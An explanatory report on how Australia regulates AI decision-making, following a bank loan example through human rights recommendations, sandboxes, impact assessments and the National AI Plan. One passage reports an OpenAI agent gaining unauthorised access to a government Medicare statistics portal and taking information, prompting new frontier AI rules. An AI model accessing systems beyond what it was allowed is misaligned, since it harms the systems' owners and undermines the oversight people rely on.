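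The Commission and the Actuaries Institute had already produced guidance for insurers in 2022. According to iTnews' *AI safeguards needed to prevent discrimination*, the guidance explains how to comply with federal discrimination law when using AI to price or underwrite insurance. Elayne Grace, the institute's chief executive, said that actuaries had little guidance or case law to rely on. Insurers have a stronger reason to read this guidance than banks have to complete a human rights impact assessment, because the guidance covers laws that insurers must already follow.

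### Which rule would a sandbox relax?

The Final Report describes two quite different models for a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, runs a sandbox that lets a firm test an eligible financial product for up to 24 months without the licence it would normally need. The firm must have adequate compensation arrangements, and its total customer exposure cannot exceed $5 million.

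In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office opened a sandbox through which it gives advice. One participant was NHS Digital, a part of England's health service that was building a central system for patients to consent to sharing their data, including with COVID-19 vaccine researchers. The regulator advised it on privacy, consent and compliance with data protection law. NHS Digital became more confident that its service would respect patients' rights, and the regulator learned more about how health bodies share data. The Final Report does not mention the regulator waiving any rules.

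The Commission wanted one or more sandboxes focused on human rights, but did not say which rule they would relax. A suitable rule is hard to find. Companies do not need a licence to make decisions with AI, so a sandbox could not waive that requirement. Suspending discrimination law would expose real applicants to the harm the sandbox is meant to prevent. A sandbox could suspend the notification duty in Recommendation 10 if Parliament enacted it, but then people would not know they were part of a test. The British model therefore suits the Commission's purpose better. One suggestion in the consultation was that companies join voluntarily, with no incentive except the chance to work with the regulator.

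The European Union's AI Act takes another approach, keeping the rules but relaxing the penalties. As passed in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. A company in a sandbox that follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

Supporters, including Microsoft and Capgemini, told the Commission that sandboxes encourage companies to talk openly with regulators and find problems early. A bank, for example, could learn that a feature was unacceptable before spending much on it. Critics fear that regulators will favour certain start-ups, that people in the tests will have too little protection, and that sandboxes will make it too easy to enter high-risk fields. The Commission added that a company may be reluctant to show a regulator a commercially sensitive algorithm.

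ASIC's experience supports some of these concerns. In the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), Maha El Dimachki reports that ASIC had accepted 19 of 103 applications since 2020. She warns against judging a sandbox by its numbers and says the acceptance rate is similar to those abroad, but she also found that ASIC had learned little from participants. ASIC had said in 2017 that it would not monitor or supervise them because they would be unlicensed. The rules also effectively exclude major banks, whose licences already cover most of what they might test, so the bank in the example could not have used the sandbox for its loan model.

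The government has agreed to replace the scheme. According to the Australian Treasury's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), it will seek to repeal the current law so that ASIC can design a more flexible version. It also supports ASIC considering sandboxes for particular technologies. El Dimachki mentions that such sandboxes cover AI overseas, but the response does not propose one for AI.

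### Standards, certification and government contracts

Recommendation 14 also covers voluntary standards and certification. A standard might specify how to test a credit model for bias, and a certificate would show customers that the model had passed. Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, had proposed a "Turing Stamp" for ethical AI, with independent audits.

The Digital Industry Group (DIGI) opposed certification of any kind. It doubted that enough experts could be found to run a scheme, or that a label would help the public make better decisions. The Actuaries Institute objected only to a general scheme for AI, and wanted certification tailored to each sector and its risks. That seems more workable, since a test for a lending model would reveal little about a medical device. But DIGI's doubt about labels still applies, because someone who needs a car loan will probably choose a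 lender on price and the chance of approval, whatever certificate its model has.

The government now plans compulsory standards for large data centres and AI training, and intends to introduce a bill early in 2027, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*. The expectations it has announced for data centres concern the environment and the national interest, not whether a bank's model treats applicants fairly.

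Procurement could have more effect on suppliers, because the government can refuse to buy. The core rule of federal purchasing is value for money, and Recommendation 16 would also require suppliers to protect human rights when they design AI decision-making tools. The Commission suggested making every vendor of such a tool complete a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). A vendor that changed its product to win a government contract might then sell the improved version to banks, though models that banks built for themselves would be unaffected.

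Some respondents doubted that Australia had enough buying power to impose its own standards on products made for larger markets. Trade secrets are another obstacle, and the AI Now Institute, a US research group, suggested that contracts require vendors to waive them. KPMG Australia wanted suppliers from high-risk countries to show that they met international human rights standards, not only their local law.

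### What a human reviewer can add

Recommendation 17 proposes guidance on two kinds of human involvement, reviewing individual decisions and overseeing the whole system. The Commission considers it good practice to let people ask for a review by someone with the authority, skills and information to correct a mistake. The bank's reviewer could do little except confirm the refusal if he saw only the applicant's score, but if he could also see that the model had marked her down for her career break, he could consider her present salary and overturn the decision.

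A human reviewer might also make the decision worse. Several respondents, including the AI Now Institute and the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law, warned that people can bring their own prejudices. A reviewer who thinks mothers are unreliable workers would not help this applicant. Others pointed out that AI already outperforms people at some tasks, so overruling it could reduce accuracy. These objections are good reasons to test human review in the same way as the model, by comparing how often reviewers overturn refusals for men and women and whether those loans are repaid.

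Oversight of the whole system can also reveal problems that individual reviews miss. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and most refused applicants will never ask for a review. A bank that regularly compared approval rates across groups could notice that women with career breaks were approved less often, even if none of them had complained.

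## How much of this should be compulsory?

National Australia Bank helped write a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for banks, but no law requires it or its competitors to use one. The Australian Human Rights Commission intended HRIAs to be voluntary for companies. It wanted Parliament to legislate on notification, liability and evidence, but wanted the government only to encourage impact assessments and human review. Respondents disagreed about whether this was too much or too little to ask of companies.

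### What respondents wanted

Much of the argument was about two alternatives to ordinary legislation. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, such as a code of practice. Under co-regulation, the industry helps write the rules, and legislation makes them enforceable. The Australian Human Rights Commission lists Microsoft, Telstra, the Digital Industry Group (DIGI) and the consultancies KPMG Australia and PwC among those who saw flexibility as an advantage of both, because the rules could change as AI did and leave companies room to innovate. Industry's other main arguments against the particular proposals for legislation were that existing law was adequate and new duties would be costly.

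Most respondents thought self-regulation should not be the only protection, including the Law Council of Australia and Pymetrics, a company that sold AI hiring assessments. Industry supported some of the proposals. Microsoft, DIGI and KPMG Australia wanted the government to develop a human rights impact assessment tool, and the Australian Industry Group supported regulatory sandboxes.

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Submission to AHRC Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020) makes the clearest case against relying on voluntary rules. The centre, a legal organisation in Sydney, noted that the Australian Banking Association had published accessibility principles, but banks still introduced touchscreen payment terminals that blind customers could not easily use, including the Commonwealth Bank's "Albert" machine. Blind customers began a discrimination case in March 2018,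 and by January 2019 the Commonwealth Bank had agreed to improve the machines. A binding law seems to have secured a change that the voluntary principles had not.

But the Public Interest Advocacy Centre did not think binding law was enough. Its submission also criticises Australia's disability standards for public transport, which are law but have no effective system for checking compliance. People with disability have to complain, and if they go to court they risk having to pay the other side's costs. The centre wanted independent regulators that use strong powers, and mandatory accessibility standards for companies as well as government. It reasoned that a person with disability needs a service to be accessible whoever provides it. The same reasoning could apply to loan and welfare applicants, though the centre's examples concern accessibility, not AI.

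Researchers at UNSW Sydney objected to how the proposals separated decisions that use AI from those that do not. In the Allens Hub's *AHRC Discussion Paper on Human Rights and Technology* (2020), they pointed out that the definition of AI in the Commission's Discussion Paper would cover a pocket calculator but miss Robodebt. They wanted lawmakers to start from the kind of decision and the method used to make it. This approach could lead to strict rules. For example, they suggested that some uses of data analysis have no place in criminal sentencing, and they supported a moratorium on police facial recognition. They also thought that a human should reconsider any AI-informed decision that someone challenges, whereas the Commission recommended only guidance on human review.

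The Allens Hub opposed one binding proposal in particular, a presumption that an AI-informed decision is unlawful if nobody can give a reasonable explanation for it. The researchers doubted that the federal Parliament had the constitutional power to make private decisions unlawful on this ground. The Final Report does not recommend such a presumption for companies.

### Why the Commission left impact assessments voluntary

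KPMG Australia and the law firm Maurice Blackburn were among those who wanted human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) to be compulsory, particularly for government. Microsoft and the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law thought voluntary HRIAs could have considerable influence, for instance if procurement rules encouraged them. Two respondents said an HRIA protects people only within a strong regulatory framework.

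The Australian Human Rights Commission did not propose compulsory human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) for non-government bodies "at this point", which left the question open. It gives little explanation in Chapter 7, beyond referring to the government's aim of keeping compliance costs proportionate to risk and saying that an HRIA is effective only if the process is rigorous. A company that did one only because it had to might treat it as a formality.

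There was also a practical difficulty in 2021, because the tool companies would use did not exist. This is a good reason for delay, but it no longer applies to banks, which have had a tool since 2023. The Commission also recommended compulsory HRIAs for the government's own AI-informed decisions despite this difficulty.

The decision is hard to reconcile with the Australian Human Rights Commission's view of voluntary ethics codes in the same chapter. The Commission found that many codes had done little to protect people, mainly because they were vague and companies' conduct fell far short of their promises. An engineer cannot tell what to build from a principle such as "do no harm". The Commission concluded that a code should supplement the law and never replace it.

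An HRIA largely avoids the first problem. It is based on human rights law, which has agreed norms and decided cases, and the banking tool includes specific questions about matters such as training data. But a voluntary HRIA does nothing about the second problem, since a company that ignores its own ethics code can also ignore an HRIA.

The Commission could reply that it meant human rights impact assessments to work alongside legal obligations. A bank that had to notify applicants, accept liability for its decisions and produce evidence in court would have good commercial reasons to check its model first. This is coherent, but it depends on Parliament enacting Recommendations 10, 11 and 13. Parliament has passed only a weaker disclosure duty, in the Privacy Act, so companies now have the voluntary measures without most of the legal pressure meant to support them.

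### Evidence on voluntary codes

The Final Report cites a 2018 experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision at work. They told some participants to consider the code, and compared their answers with those of a control group. According to the Commission, this instruction "had no observed effect".

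The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code does not change much. It is weaker evidence about company policies, because the scenarios were hypothetical and no employer was enforcing the code. If a bank's managers refused to launch any model without an HRIA, its developers would have a much stronger reason to take the questions seriously.

Australian companies seem to overestimate how well they follow voluntary principles. The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed about 400 executives for the Responsible AI Index 2024, which the government's National AI Centre commissioned. The firm found that 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that this was correct in only 29 per cent of cases. It judged this from the businesses' own accounts of which practices they had adopted. The result does not show that compulsion would work better.

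### Evidence on binding rules

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce a law on hiring algorithms that the Final Report had cited in draft. The law requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

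Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not assist decisions enough for the law to apply, so the missing documents do not prove that they all broke the law. The researchers' main criticism was that employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them that an outsider cannot tell a violation from a lawful omission.

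Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

This suggests that a binding rule achieves little if companies decide whether it covers them and nobody checks. Supporters of voluntary measures might take it as proof that compulsion fails, but that reading is less plausible. Australia could easily repeat the mistake of letting companies decide whether they are covered, because Recommendation 10 and the new Privacy Act duty both depend on how much the technology contributed to a decision. Relying on complaints would also be a mistake, because a refused applicant may not know that a model was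 involved.

The European Union has made impact assessments compulsory for some organisations. Article 27 of its AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to hire staff is generally exempt.

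The bank in the car loan example would therefore have to do an assessment if it operated in the EU. It would describe how it planned to use the model, who might be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans would oversee the model, and what it would do if harm occurred, including how people could complain. It would then have to notify a regulator of the results, but it would not need the regulator's approval, so the EU duty is weaker than the safety case that Yeung and colleagues recommend. The regulator would at least know whether the bank had done an assessment.

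The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied this duty from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. There is little evidence yet on whether these assessments change how lenders treat people.

### The guardrails that Australia proposed and dropped

The Australian Government had not responded to the Final Report by March 2023, two years after the date on it. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would have required organisations to manage risks, test their systems, keep records and allow human oversight. Organisations would also have had to tell people about AI-enabled decisions and give those affected a way to challenge the outcome.

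This would have turned much of what the Australian Human Rights Commission had only encouraged into law. The consultation paper offered three options: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other laws would follow, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard with nearly identical guardrails for companies to follow in the meantime.

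The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, soon opposed the proposal. Its interim report of August 2025, summarised in Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), recommended pausing all work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps.

In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission advised that the government should consider AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, for uses where existing rules cannot be adapted and technology-neutral rules would be unworkable or inadequate. The report estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next decade, and warns that badly designed regulation could hold back its adoption. The estimate does not measure what the guardrails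 would have cost.

Two of the Australian Human Rights Commission's three binding proposals, the technology-neutral Recommendations 11 and 13, could pass this test. Recommendation 10 would probably fail it, since the Privacy Act already has a broader disclosure duty. The Productivity Commission itself recommended a new binding duty, which would require organisations to handle personal information in a way that is fair and reasonable in the circumstances.

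The Law Council of Australia took a position between the two. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it agreed that AI-specific law should be a last resort and preferred targeted legislation to a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed pausing the guardrails, because companies were adopting AI so quickly. These views are compatible because the government could have introduced the guardrails by amending existing laws.

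Others wanted a dedicated law. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended one for high-risk uses. In August 2025 Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told *The Guardian* that Australia urgently needed new legislative guardrails, and called for bias testing, auditing and human oversight. In 2021 the Commission had wanted to leave much of this to guidance.

### What the National AI Plan decided

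The government settled this question in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves existing regulators in charge of their own fields. The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails, but Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a national AI plan* describes them as "officially abandoned". The Productivity Commission called them a previous proposal in its report about a week after the plan. According to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, the government rejected the standalone AI law that Husic, by then a former minister, had supported. In its response to the Senate committee, the government repeated that it would rely on existing law.

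Companies received more voluntary guidance. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that in October 2025 the National AI Centre effectively replaced the 2024 voluntary standard with six recommended practices. The Australian Government also promised to clarify how existing laws apply, because businesses said uncertainty about liability was discouraging them from adopting AI. Recommendation 11 was meant to remove the same kind of uncertainty.

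The plan's main new institution was the AI Safety Institute, with $29.9 million in funding. The institute studies what AI models can do and the harm their use causes people. Its work on harm would cover a biased lending model, though existing regulators would still have to enforce the law. By July 2026 the institute had begun safety tests on frontier systems (the most advanced AI models), according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

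### Binding rules return, for other companies

The government had said in the plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. This was tested on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and took information from it. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and has since apologised.

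On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding standards for companies that develop frontier AI, and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they will also have to publish safety frameworks. The government has yet to set the financial penalties, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the portal breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst cases of non-compliance.

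Unions welcomed the announcement. The Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* says the new protections will be part of the AI standards legislation the government had already planned for early 2027.

The planned regime for frontier companies resembles the independent oversight that the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for companies lacked. But it applies to companies that build the most advanced models, while the Commission was mainly concerned with companies that use AI to make decisions about people. The table shows what the current measures would mean for the bank's loan model.

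| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it bind the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Begins on 10 December 2026 | Yes |
| Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Dropped | Probably, had Parliament enacted them |
| Safety and security standards for frontier AI | Announced; no legislation yet | No, unless it developed frontier models |
| Digital duty of care requiring AI companies to build in safety | Planned | Unlikely for a loan decision |
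| Framework for automated decisions by federal agencies | In development | No |
| Second round of privacy reform | The government plans to consult | Possibly |

Privacy reform is the most likely source of new duties for the bank. The Australian Government has not said what the reform will contain, but one option is the fair and reasonable duty that the Productivity Commission recommended. Under that duty, the refused applicant could argue that it was unfair to use her years out of work against her, whether a model or a loan officer did so. The duty would not require the bank to assess the model before using it, but an assessment would make the bank's decision easier to defend.
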